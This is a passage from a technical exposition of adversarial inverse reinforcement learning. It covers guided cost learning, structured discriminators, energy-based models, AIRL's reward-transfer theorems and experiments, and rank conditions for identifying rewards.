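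The real-world tests used a PR2 research robot. People guided its arm by hand to record 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. A cost function that the researchers wrote by hand made it move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only through camera images. The pouring scores below are the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

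| Task | Cost function | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained along with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack | Neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | Neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring | Linear in its parameters | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The last column is the best test of whether the method learned a usable cost. On the dish rack, the finished cost could also train policies for other slots. On the pouring task, a new policy trained on the finished cost did much worse than the policy learned alongside it. Finn, Levine and Abbeel concluded that for complex motions the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases, which is also what GAIL users end up doing.

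### The structured discriminator

The optimal discriminator for a policy with trajectory probabilities q(τ) is p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), where p(τ) is the expert's probability. Finn and colleagues replaced the unknown p with the maximum-entropy model and kept the known q:

D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

This structured discriminator is easy to build from an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier computes a number, the log-odds log D − log(1 − D), and passes it through a sigmoid function to get a probability. Here the log-odds are

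−c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ),

so the network outputs −c, the program subtracts log q, and a trainable constant takes the place of −log Z. The classifier is optimal when exp(−c)/Z equals p, whatever the policy is.

Suppose the expert chooses trajectory A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the policy chooses each with probability 0.5.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal D | 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 | 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 |
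| Log-odds | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| Log-odds + log q | −0.223 | −1.609 |

The numbers in the last row are log 0.8 and log 0.2, the expert's log-probabilities. They differ by log 4, which is the difference in reward that would lead a maximum-entropy expert to choose A four times as often as B.

Once the policy learns to choose A with probability 0.8, the optimal D is 1/2 for both trajectories and the log-odds are both 0. The output of an ordinary discriminator then no longer distinguishes A from B. In the structured discriminator, log q is now −0.223 for A and −1.609 for B, so −c − log Z must equal these same values for the log-odds to be zero. It had these values before, so the cost network did not need to change as the policy improved. Finn and colleagues suggested that this might make training more stable, but their paper has no experiments.

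These numbers can be interpreted as rewards only if the expert fits the maximum-entropy model. An expert who chooses A four times out of five from habit, without caring which trajectory occurs, would produce the same table. At convergence, the policy contains the same information, because log q equals the expert's log-probability. A separate cost network can add something only through its form, which determines how it divides a trajectory's total among steps and what it outputs for trajectories that neither the expert nor the policy produces. Comparing whole trajectories does not determine how the total is divided among steps. The trajectory-level method performed poorly when Fu and colleagues later implemented it, and AIRL applies the structured discriminator to single steps instead.

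### Proof of the equivalence

Finn and colleagues showed that training this discriminator and its policy amounts to guided cost learning. The proof uses the even mixture μ of the expert's and the policy's trajectories, which is what the discriminator sees during training. The model's version of this mixture is

m(τ) = ½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ).

With this shorthand, D = exp(−c)/(2Zm) and 1 − D = q/(2m). Let E_p, E_q and E_μ stand for averages over trajectories from the expert, the policy and the mixture. Putting D into the cross-entropy loss gives

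L(D) = E_p[c] + log Z + 2 E_μ[log m] − E_q[log q] + 2 log 2.

The best Z is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. Only log Z and the term with log m depend on Z, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

1/Z = E_μ[exp(−c)/(Z² m)], and therefore Z = E_μ[exp(−c)/m].

Guided cost learning uses this estimate, with demonstrations mixed into the samples and m as the probability in the importance weights. The discriminator learns this estimate as a constant in its last layer.

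With this Z, the discriminator's gradient is also the IRL gradient. If ∂c is the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's weights, the discriminator's loss has the gradient

E_p[∂c] − E_μ[exp(−c) ∂c/m] / Z.

The IRL loss is E_p[c] + log E_μ[exp(−c)/m]. If m counts as a constant, its gradient is

E_p[∂c] − E_μ[exp(−c) ∂c/m] / E_μ[exp(−c)/m].

The last denominator is the optimal Z, so the two gradients are equal. A step that improves the classifier therefore also improves the fit of the cost to the demonstrations.

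For the policy, Finn and colleagues add together the two generator losses that Goodfellow and colleagues had used, log(1 − D) and −log D. Their sum is the negative of the log-odds, so the average loss is

E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c] + E_q[log q] + log Z.

The term E_q[log q] is the negative entropy of the policy's trajectories, and log Z is constant while the policy trains, so the policy minimises expected cost minus entropy, as in guided cost learning. This match depends on the choice of loss, because GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), would not give it even with a structured discriminator.

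### The conditions behind the proof

The program must be able to compute q, the generator's probability of producing a given sample. This is easy for a policy, which outputs a probability for each action, but impossible for most image generators, which turn noise into a picture without computing how probable the picture was. When q is available, the policy can also be fitted directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that the adversarial method still has an advantage when the policy is too simple to represent everything the expert does. For example, an expert might pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, while the policy can only choose a direction from a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood spreads the curve over both routes and puts its peak in the middle, where the obstacle is. A flexible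 cost function can represent both routes, and a policy that minimises this cost would settle on one of them. The paper's evidence is earlier experience with IRL, including the robot experiments of Finn, Levine and Abbeel.

The proof also treats m as a constant in the IRL loss, although m contains the cost. Finn and colleagues justify this by noting that m only corrects for how often each trajectory appears among the samples, which does not affect the true log Z. In practice, m does not need to be frozen, because ordinary differentiation of the discriminator's loss produces the right-hand side of the equivalence.

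The proof uses the model's probabilities in m in place of the expert's, so the estimate of Z is exact only when the model is already right. Finn and colleagues call the estimate unbiased whatever the generator does, which is true if the weights contain the expert's real probabilities. Suppose the cost network starts by giving A and B a cost of 0 each, so that the true Z is 2, while the policy chooses A with probability 0.9. Solving the equation for the best Z gives about 1.45. The gradient on A's cost is then 0.06, whereas the exact gradient, the expert's probability of A minus the model's, is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The cost of A still moves in the right direction, but the gradient is only a fifth as large.

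Dai and Du (2026) describe the same property in a more general setting in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. In noise-contrastive estimation, a classifier learns to separate data from noise whose probabilities are known, and the model of the data forms part of the classifier. The structured discriminator uses this method with the policy as the noise. Its gradient exactly matches the maximum-likelihood gradient only when the model equals the data distribution, but with enough data, training also ends at that distribution if the model can represent it. If the noise is easy to tell from the data, the classifier succeeds without learning much about the data. As the policy improves, the comparisons become harder for the cost network.

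The remaining condition concerns the dynamics. If they are deterministic, the policy's probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities. If they are random, the product also includes the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Finn and colleagues point out in a footnote that the model of the expert contains the same transition probabilities, so they cancel in D. The discriminator therefore needs only the action probabilities in both cases.

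This cancellation does not fix the model from the first section, which treats chance outcomes as if the traveller could choose them. According to Dai and Du, the value of an action in this model includes the logarithm of the average of exp V over the next states, where V is the soft value, whereas the maximum causal entropy model uses the average of V. The logarithm is never lower than that average, so a small chance of a very good outcome counts for too much. If the traveller takes the risky shortcut, a successful trip and a failed one contain the same choice, so the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's is the same for both. The optimal structured discriminator therefore gives both trips the same cost, even though the failed one ended in a heavy penalty. When the dynamics are random, the cost recovered for a trajectory reflects how probable the expert's choices were, but not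 how well they turned out.

### Adversarial training of energy-based models

Maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of an energy-based model, which gives any object x, such as an image, the probability exp(−E(x))/Z. The learned energy function E corresponds to the cost. Maximum likelihood lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples from the model. These samples usually come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which changes a sample in many small random steps until its distribution matches the model's. MCMC can take a very long time to move between separate clusters of probable samples.

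The equivalence makes it possible to avoid MCMC by training a generator to supply the samples. Finn and colleagues extend their method to any energy-based model whose generator has computable probabilities, although their printed formulas for this case reverse the sign of the energy in the loss and in the discriminator. Kim and Bengio (2016) had already proposed a similar scheme in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, using a generator whose probabilities cannot be computed. They treated its samples as if they came from the energy-based model, without importance weights.

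Their estimate is wrong whenever the generator and the model differ. In the two-trajectory example, if the energies are already correct, at 0 for A and log 4 for B, but the generator still produces A and B equally often, Kim and Bengio's gradient on A's energy is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so training moves the energy away from its correct value. The structured discriminator's gradient is zero. In the earlier case, with equal energies and a generator that produces A nine times in ten, Kim and Bengio's gradient is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which raises A's energy when it should fall. The error disappears once the generator matches the model, so their method depends on the generator matching the model again after every change in the energy.

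The entropy bonus is also harder to compute without the generator's probabilities. Kim and Bengio approximated it from the spread of the generator's activations. Their energy function matched the data on two simple two-dimensional datasets, and the generator produced recognisable digits, faces and bedrooms, but they judged these results by eye. They wanted an energy function partly because an ordinary discriminator may lose much of what it has learned as the generator improves.

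Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explained in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* why this happens. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the discriminator is the only source of the generator's training signal. If the discriminator still rated some real samples above others once the generator matched the data, the generator would shift toward the higher-rated samples and stop matching. The two can only be stable together if the discriminator is flat. An entropy bonus supplies an opposing signal, because it pushes the generator toward the less probable samples. In their version, the discriminator assigns a cost, and training solves

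maximise over c: min over the generator of [E_gen[c] − E_data[c] − entropy of the generator].

This is Ho and Ermon's objective with a constant regulariser, applied to samples instead of state-action pairs. Dai and colleagues proved that at the solution the generator matches the data and the cost c(x) is the energy, −log p(x) plus a constant. Without the entropy term, the cost is the same for every sample that occurs in the data. For samples that never occur, the theory guarantees only that the cost is at least that high, so it doesn't determine an imitation learner's reward there.

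Adding an entropy bonus to an ordinary discriminator's loss does not have the same effect. The optimal ordinary discriminator still depends only on the ratio of the data's probability to the generator's, so it can distinguish between samples only if the generator does not match the data. GAIL's policy therefore does not quite match the expert when it has an entropy bonus. To retain the energy when the generator matches the data perfectly, the discriminator must contain q, as in Finn and colleagues' method, or have a different loss, as in this one.

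Dai and colleagues tested four models on two-dimensional data, and all four produced perfect samples. The ordinary GAN and a version of their own model without the entropy term learned flat energies, while the two models with entropy terms learned energies close to the shape of the data. Good samples are therefore not evidence that a discriminator is informative. The method of approximating the entropy also mattered. On a dataset with 90% of its points in one of two clusters, a model that estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples learned the right proportions, but a model that used a lower bound on the entropy wrongly gave the smaller cluster the lower energy. A policy with computable action probabilities does not need these approximations for the entropy of its actions.

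Training against a generator is now one of several methods for energy-based models. Dai and Du's survey includes short MCMC runs, noise-contrastive estimation and score matching. Score matching fits the gradient of the log-probability with respect to x, which does not involve Z because Z does not depend on x. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps, learn such gradients at many noise levels. New samplers for the older approach also continue to appear, such as the fast non-MCMC method for discrete variables in *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation* (Kubo and Goto, 2025). *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) still uses classification, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (2024) applies maximum-entropy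 IRL to diffusion models.

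## Adversarial IRL: separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to run the structured discriminator, and it failed on three of four simulated tasks. They made it work by having the discriminator classify single steps instead of whole trajectories. This version imitated the expert well, but the function it learned depended on the expert's environment. AIRL therefore splits that function into a reward and a correction for the dynamics, so that a user can use the reward to train a new policy in a new environment.

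### From whole trajectories to single steps

Fu and colleagues call the trajectory-level method GAN-GCL, short for generative adversarial network guided cost learning. With 50 demonstrations per task, it did reasonably well only on Pendulum, where a motor has to swing a pole upright. On Swimmer, where a simulated chain of links has to swim, it scored −10.6, compared with 141.1 for the expert and −11.5 for a random policy. Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories. They also report that the discriminator overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

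A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories can be almost certain about one even when no single step is far from the expert's, because a trajectory's log-odds are the sum of the log-odds of its steps. If one step has log-odds of 0.1, a discriminator that classifies the step alone outputs 0.52. For a trajectory of 100 such steps, the log-odds are 10 and the output is 0.99995. The policy then gets one number for 100 actions, with no indication of which ones to change. Fifty demonstrations also provide only 50 positive examples for a trajectory classifier, while a step classifier gets one from every recorded step.

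The per-step discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function. The policy's reward is again the log-odds:

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The policy therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as in the trajectory-level method.

The trajectory-level discriminator does not reduce to this one mathematically. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes the per-step version as a local surrogate that keeps one term of the trajectory's sum. A classifier of isolated steps also has to take into account how often the expert and the policy reach each state. *f-IRL* (2020) sets AIRL's discriminator equal to the optimal classifier of state-action pairs, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ). Solving for f gives

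f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)),

where π_E is the expert's policy and ρ_E(s) and ρ(s) are the total discounted counts of a state for the expert and the learner.

In the corridor, the expert always steps right, so log π_E is 0 for every step to the right. If the learner steps left half the time on square 1, its count for that square is 1.82 and the expert's is 1, so f is −0.60 for stepping right there. On square 2, where the expert's count is 1.1 times the learner's, f is 0.10. These differences come from the learner's behavior, not the expert's goal, and they disappear when the learner visits each state as often as the expert does.

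The same algebra makes the policy's reward log(ρ_E/ρ). *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) concludes that AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected value of log(ρ/ρ_E) under the learner's counts, whereas GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *f-IRL* rejects this conclusion because the derivation uses an ordinary discriminator, while AIRL's contains π. This objection matters less if f can be any function of state and action, since both discriminators then have the same optimum, and more for the restricted f that AIRL uses to recover rewards.

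When the policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But the structured discriminator outputs 1/2 only if exp f(s, a) equals π(a|s), which is now the expert's probability. Therefore

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s, a),

the expert's soft advantage, because a maximum-entropy expert chooses each action with probability exp A(s, a). No partition function is necessary, since the expert's action probabilities already add up to one.

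Kang points out that an analyst could also estimate the expert's action probabilities directly from the recordings, as behavioural cloning does. To provide more than a cloned policy, AIRL has to recover a reward from the advantage.

### Why the advantage does not transfer

The advantage f is a valid reward in the environment where the expert acted. Since exp f sums to one over the actions in each state, the soft value of every state under the reward f is log 1 = 0. An agent trained on f therefore has no reason to look ahead and prefers the same actions as the expert. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled, because it scores each action by what was optimal under the original dynamics.

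A small example shows what goes wrong when the dynamics change. An agent starts in state A. Action 1 leads to G, where the agent stays and receives a reward of 1 at every step, and action 2 leads to T, where it stays and receives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the value of G is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the value of A is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the value of T is 0. At A, the advantage is 9 − 9 = 0 for action 1 and 0 − 9 = −9 for action 2. The advantage in G and T is 0 because the agent can only stay there.

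Now suppose the two actions swap effects, so that action 1 leads to T and action 2 leads to G. The table compares an agent trained on the old advantages with one trained on a reward of 1 for being in G and 0 elsewhere.

| Action at A | Led to before | Leads to now | Return under the old advantages | Return under the state reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | T | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | T | G | −9 | 9 |

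The advantage reward still favours action 1, so it sends the agent to T forever. The state reward sends the agent to G. The advantage depended on both the value of G and the fact that action 1 led there, and action 1 no longer does.

GAIL's reward has the same weakness during training. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward depends on occupancy measures, and therefore on the dynamics, so it fails to transfer. The paper calls this a major drawback for predicting behaviour under changed conditions.

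Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics if both rewards give the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. In the example, the state reward is disentangled with respect to the old and new effects of the two actions, but the advantage is not.

### The AIRL discriminator

AIRL keeps the per-step discriminator but gives f a particular form:

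D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)),

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and g and h are separate learned functions. The terms with h have the form of reward shaping, with h in place of Φ, and are meant to absorb any shaping in the advantage. Fu and colleagues also allow g to depend on the action, but their argument for transfer requires g to depend on the state alone.

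This form fits because, if the true reward r depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage is

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Setting g = r and h = V therefore reproduces the advantage exactly. In the example, g is 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, and h is 10 at G, 9 at A and 0 at T. The step from A to G has f = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, the step from A to T has f = 0 + 0 − 9 = −9, and staying in G has f = 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. These are the same advantages as before, but the reward is now separate from the values. g(s) alone could not represent them, because the two actions at A have different advantages.

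At best, the split between g and h is unique up to a constant. If h rises by c in every state and g rises by (1 − γ)c, the changes cancel in f. With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 10 to h adds 1 to g everywhere. Adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy if episodes cannot end early, but it can when they vary in length, as a later section explains.

Training repeats these steps:

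1. Run the current policy and record its transitions (s, a, s′).
2. Train g and h by logistic regression to distinguish the expert's transitions from the policy's. For every transition, including the expert's, the program computes the probability that the current policy gives to the action.
3. Give each of the policy's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s).
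4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method. Fu and colleagues used TRPO.

To transfer the reward, the user keeps g and trains a new policy on it in the new environment. The open-source library `imitation` follows the same design. It subtracts the log-probability of the action from the reward network's output, rejects policies that cannot supply these probabilities, and returns the reward network without the shaping terms for use in testing.

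In practice, a reward trained against the current policy can lose the signal it gave to earlier ones, so it may be hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward. The theory does not cover this problem. Finn, Levine and Abbeel had seen a similar weakness when a new policy trained on the finished cost function from their pouring task did poorly. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat by mixing samples from the previous 20 iterations into the discriminator's training data. This departs slightly from the derivation, because the formula for D contains the probability of an action under only one policy. For the continuous control tasks, they made g a linear function and h a network with two layers of 32 units.

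### The theorems and their premises

Fu and colleagues support this design with three results. They give conditions under which a state-only reward transfers, claim that only state-only rewards can transfer to all dynamics, and apply the argument to AIRL.

The sufficiency theorem applies when the true reward r(s) and the reward r′(s) found by IRL both depend only on the state, they produce the same maximum-entropy policy in the training environment, and the dynamics are decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them, and the dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Under these conditions, r′ equals r plus a constant, so r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

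The proof starts from the fact that two rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy only if their soft Q-values differ by some function of the state, u(s). Substituting this into the definition of the Q-value gives

r′(s) − r(s) + u(s) = γ × (expected u(s′)).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side must be the same for every action available in s. If the dynamics are deterministic, all the states that can follow s must therefore have the same u.

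In the corridor, square 1 can lead to squares 1 and 2, square 2 to squares 1 and 3, and square 3 to squares 2 and 4. So u is equal on all four squares, and the equation then makes r′ − r the same constant everywhere. In the example with A, G and T, no state leads back to A, so the reward at A remains undetermined. This doesn't matter here, since every policy leaves A after one step.

The step from equal expectations to equal values of u requires deterministic dynamics, although Fu and colleagues do not list this among the theorem's premises. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and a coin lands heads or tails with equal probability whichever it presses. Heads and tails are linked, because each state can lead to both. But the buttons make no difference, so a maximum-entropy agent presses them equally often under every state reward, and its behaviour does not show whether it prefers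 heads. Gleave and Toyer include deterministic dynamics in their version of the theorem. They also could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo tasks are decomposable, whereas Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments are.

By the necessity theorem, a reward r′(s, a, s′) that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. The proof uses an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The agent then returns to S and receives 1 if it comes from A and −1 if it comes from B. A shaped reward that gives 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the two actions swap their effects, an agent trained on the shaped reward keeps choosing a, so it always goes through B and receives a true reward of −1 on each return to S.

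This example shows the danger of rewards that depend on the action. But the theorem as worded also rules out rewards that depend on the next state, which conflicts with the shaping result. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping preserves the maximum-entropy policy under all dynamics, and a shaped reward depends on s′. In the example, a reward of 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B still works after the swap, because it depends on the action only through its outcome. When g depends only on the state, AIRL's full function f should also transfer, because it is a shaped version of g and so in principle leads to the same policy as g in any environment.

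The recovery theorem applies the argument to AIRL itself. It has five premises:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The learned function g also depends only on the state.
3. The dynamics are deterministic.
4. The dynamics are decomposable.
5. Training reaches the global optimum, where f equals the expert's advantage.

Under these premises, g(s) = r(s) + constant and h(s) = V(s) + constant. For the proof, set the two expressions for the advantage equal:

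g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Collecting the terms in s on one side and those in s′ on the other gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for all states that can follow s. Decomposability extends this to all states, so h equals V plus a constant, and g therefore equals r plus a constant.

The first premise excludes an expert whose reward depends on its actions as well as the states they lead to, such as one that avoids effort. If g may depend on the action, it can represent the advantage with h = 0, and the reward is no longer separated from the dynamics. Kang groups the conditions into four (a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, sufficient connections and coverage of the states, and an exact optimum) and finds that the shaping ambiguity returns if any one of them fails.

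Economists, who call the same model of behaviour dynamic discrete choice, usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, such as the cost of replacing a bus engine. The other rewards then follow from the expert's action probabilities and the dynamics. This allows rewards to depend on actions, but the analyst has to know the dynamics and specify the anchor's reward correctly.

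### Where the derivation is approximate

If the dynamics are random, the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) generally cannot equal the advantage. The transition probabilities cancel in the optimal discriminator, so once the policy matches the expert, f should equal log π_E(a|s) whatever the next state is. But r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) is high after a lucky outcome and low after an unlucky one. Fu and colleagues treat f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Its average over next states is correct if g = r and h = V, but the discriminator classifies individual transitions without first averaging over next states.

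Gleave and Toyer give a related reason why there may be no function of s and s′ that works. Suppose a safe action always reaches the goal and a risky one reaches it half the time, and the expert chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. On a transition to the goal, f would have to be −0.31 if the agent took the safe action and −1.31 if it took the risky one. But f depends on the action only through the next state, which is the same in both cases.

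The derivation is also approximate while the policy is still learning. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's gradient matches the IRL gradient, but only when the policy is already optimal for the current f. Gleave and Toyer give the full conditions: there is no discounting, the dynamics are deterministic, f is already the soft advantage of some reward, and the policy is optimal for that reward. Then exp f equals π, so D is 1/2 at every step and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the maximum-entropy IRL gradient.

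Training does not ensure that f remains an advantage. For f to be one, exp f must sum to one over the actions in each state, and a network update will generally break this condition. Gleave and Toyer therefore regard their result as an explanation of why AIRL often works well in practice, not as a proof that it converges. They add that users routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems, where its objective no longer matches that of maximum causal entropy IRL. They think an algorithm derived directly from maximum causal entropy IRL would probably be more stable.

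### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. The reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, so it depended only on the state. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant, while AIRL with a g that also depended on the action learned a shaped advantage. They then drew a new transition matrix and trained policies on the learned rewards. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, but the action-dependent reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

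If the random matrices gave each action several possible outcomes, the recovery theorem did not apply and cannot explain the success. The uniqueness argument requires the expected u(s′) to be the same for all four actions in each state. With 16 states, this gives 48 equations for 16 unknown values of u, and for randomly drawn matrices, normally only a constant u satisfies them all. Random dynamics of this kind therefore provide enough information to determine a state reward, although f can still only approximate the advantage.

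*AIRL*, in the documentation of the later software package econirl, reports a run on another synthetic problem with 16 states and 4 actions, using 24,000 observations. The recovered reward had a normalised error of about 10%. The documentation's figures for changed environments measure how well the old policy performs there without retraining, so they do not test whether the reward transfers.

Fu and colleagues next used two continuous control tasks. In a small maze, a point had to reach a goal by going around a wall, on the left side during training and on the right side during testing. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. Every imitation method except GAIL learned a reward in the original environment, and TRPO then used that reward to train a new policy in the changed environment. The scores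 are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | The learned reward depends on | Changed maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, transferred policy | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |

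In the maze, a policy trained on the reward from state-only AIRL did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The learned reward showed little shaping, and a peak near the goal would be enough to guide the point around either side of the wall. With action-dependent rewards, the new policy tried to repeat the old path, which the wall now blocked.

On the ant, state-only AIRL was the only method that learned to move forward. The ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant had run sideways. State-only AIRL scored 130.3, about 41% of the score from training on the true reward, so the learned reward led the ant toward the goal but was a much poorer training signal than the true reward. The table gives no measure of the spread between runs.

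The GAIL score of −58.8 comes from a policy that had no further training after the ant lost the use of its legs, while the AIRL policies trained in the new environment, so the score does not test GAIL's reward. The best evidence for Fu and colleagues' argument is the difference between the two versions of AIRL, which both retrained. AIRL scored 130.3 when g depended only on the state and −41.4 when g could also depend on the action. Restricting the reward to states was not enough, because state-only GAN-GCL also failed. These results cover two tasks from the paper that introduced AIRL. The replications covered in a later section are a stronger test.

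### The imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on plain imitation, training and testing in the same environment with 50 demonstrations per task. The scores are again averages over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
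| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

AIRL with an action-dependent reward and GAIL performed about equally well. Each was ahead on two of the four tasks, and Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. They take this as evidence against the belief that imitating by learning a reward is less efficient than learning a policy directly. However, their evidence covers only the action-dependent reward, which did not transfer.

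The state-only version scored lower on all four tasks, and on HalfCheetah it reached about half the expert's score. One possible reason is that a state-only reward cannot represent an expert whose reward also depends on its actions. The restriction that made the reward transferable in the maze thus lowered performance in ordinary imitation, and a user who only wants a policy for the original environment has no reason to accept it.

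## When a recovered reward carries over to new dynamics

AIRL's recovery theorem rests on several assumptions about the task rather than the algorithm, including that all states in the training environment are linked and that the expert's reward depends only on the state.

### States that nothing leads to

Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition requires that shared predecessors link all the states. The example with A, G and T violates it because no state leads to A, so the demonstrations do not determine the reward at A. In the true solution, g(A) = 0 and h(A) = 9. Suppose AIRL learns g(A) = 5 and h(A) = 14 instead. Then f is still 5 + 0.9 × 10 − 14 = 0 for the step from A to G and 5 + 0 − 14 = −9 for the step from A to T, so the discriminator's loss does not change. The policy does not change either, because the agent is at A exactly once per episode and collects the extra 5 whatever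 it does next.

Now suppose the dynamics change so that action 2, which used to lead to T, lets the agent stay at A.

| Choice at A | Value under the true reward | Value under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 0 | 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 |
| Go to G | 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |

An agent trained on the learned reward would stay at A and never reach G. Training it on f instead of g would not help, because the shaping terms lower both values by 14, so the value of staying is still 36 higher.

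Fu and colleagues mention that if the agent can get from any state to any other, adding an action to each state that keeps the agent there makes the dynamics decomposable. This is only useful if the demonstrations also come from the modified environment.

### The rank condition

A user of AIRL usually does not know the transition probabilities and so cannot check whether the dynamics are decomposable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different condition, which they consider more precise and easy to satisfy in practice. They take the equation for u from the sufficiency proof, which has to hold for every action, and average it over the expert's actions. This leaves one linear equation per state:

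r′(s) − r(s) = γ × (expected u(s′)) − u(s).

Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. Their condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

The rank of P − I, its number of independent rows, is at most |S| − 1 because each row of P sums to one. If the rank equals |S| − 1, only a constant u solves (P − I)u = 0. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the discount factor is close to 1, u must then be constant, so the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. In the A-G-T example, the rank is 1 rather than the required 2, so the condition correctly fails.

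Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always meet the condition. Since P is unknown, they treat each of its rows as random, with every possible distribution over next states equally probable. They prove that as the number of states grows, P − I has exactly one singular value of zero, while the others differ from 1 by at most the order of |S|^(−1/4). The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so it is |S| − 1 with high probability. With thousands of possible next states, each probability is small and the rows average out, so P behaves much like a matrix with 1/|S| in every entry, for which P − I has one singular value of 0 and all the others equal to 1. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou found the same pattern in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. It also held when they set some transitions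 to zero to represent a barrier in a maze, although wider barriers moved the singular values further from 1.

Both papers average over actions, which discards the information that identifies the reward. With any discount factor below 1, the averaged equations have a solution u for every difference between r′ and r, so they do not rule out any reward. For the agent with two buttons and a coin, every entry of P is 1/2, so P − I has rank 1 and meets the condition, but the agent's behaviour contains no information about whether it prefers heads or tails. The matrix with 1/|S| in every entry, which the random matrices resemble, describes the same situation with more outcomes.

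The condition can also fail even when the reward is identifiable. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent moves from the middle state to each of the three with probability 1/3 and never leaves the other two. These dynamics are decomposable, but the rank is 1, not 2, so they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. That is correct if every action moves the agent at random. But the same P describes an expert with three reliable actions (left, stay and right) who chooses them equally often. Then u must be equal on all three states, and the reward is determined up to a constant.

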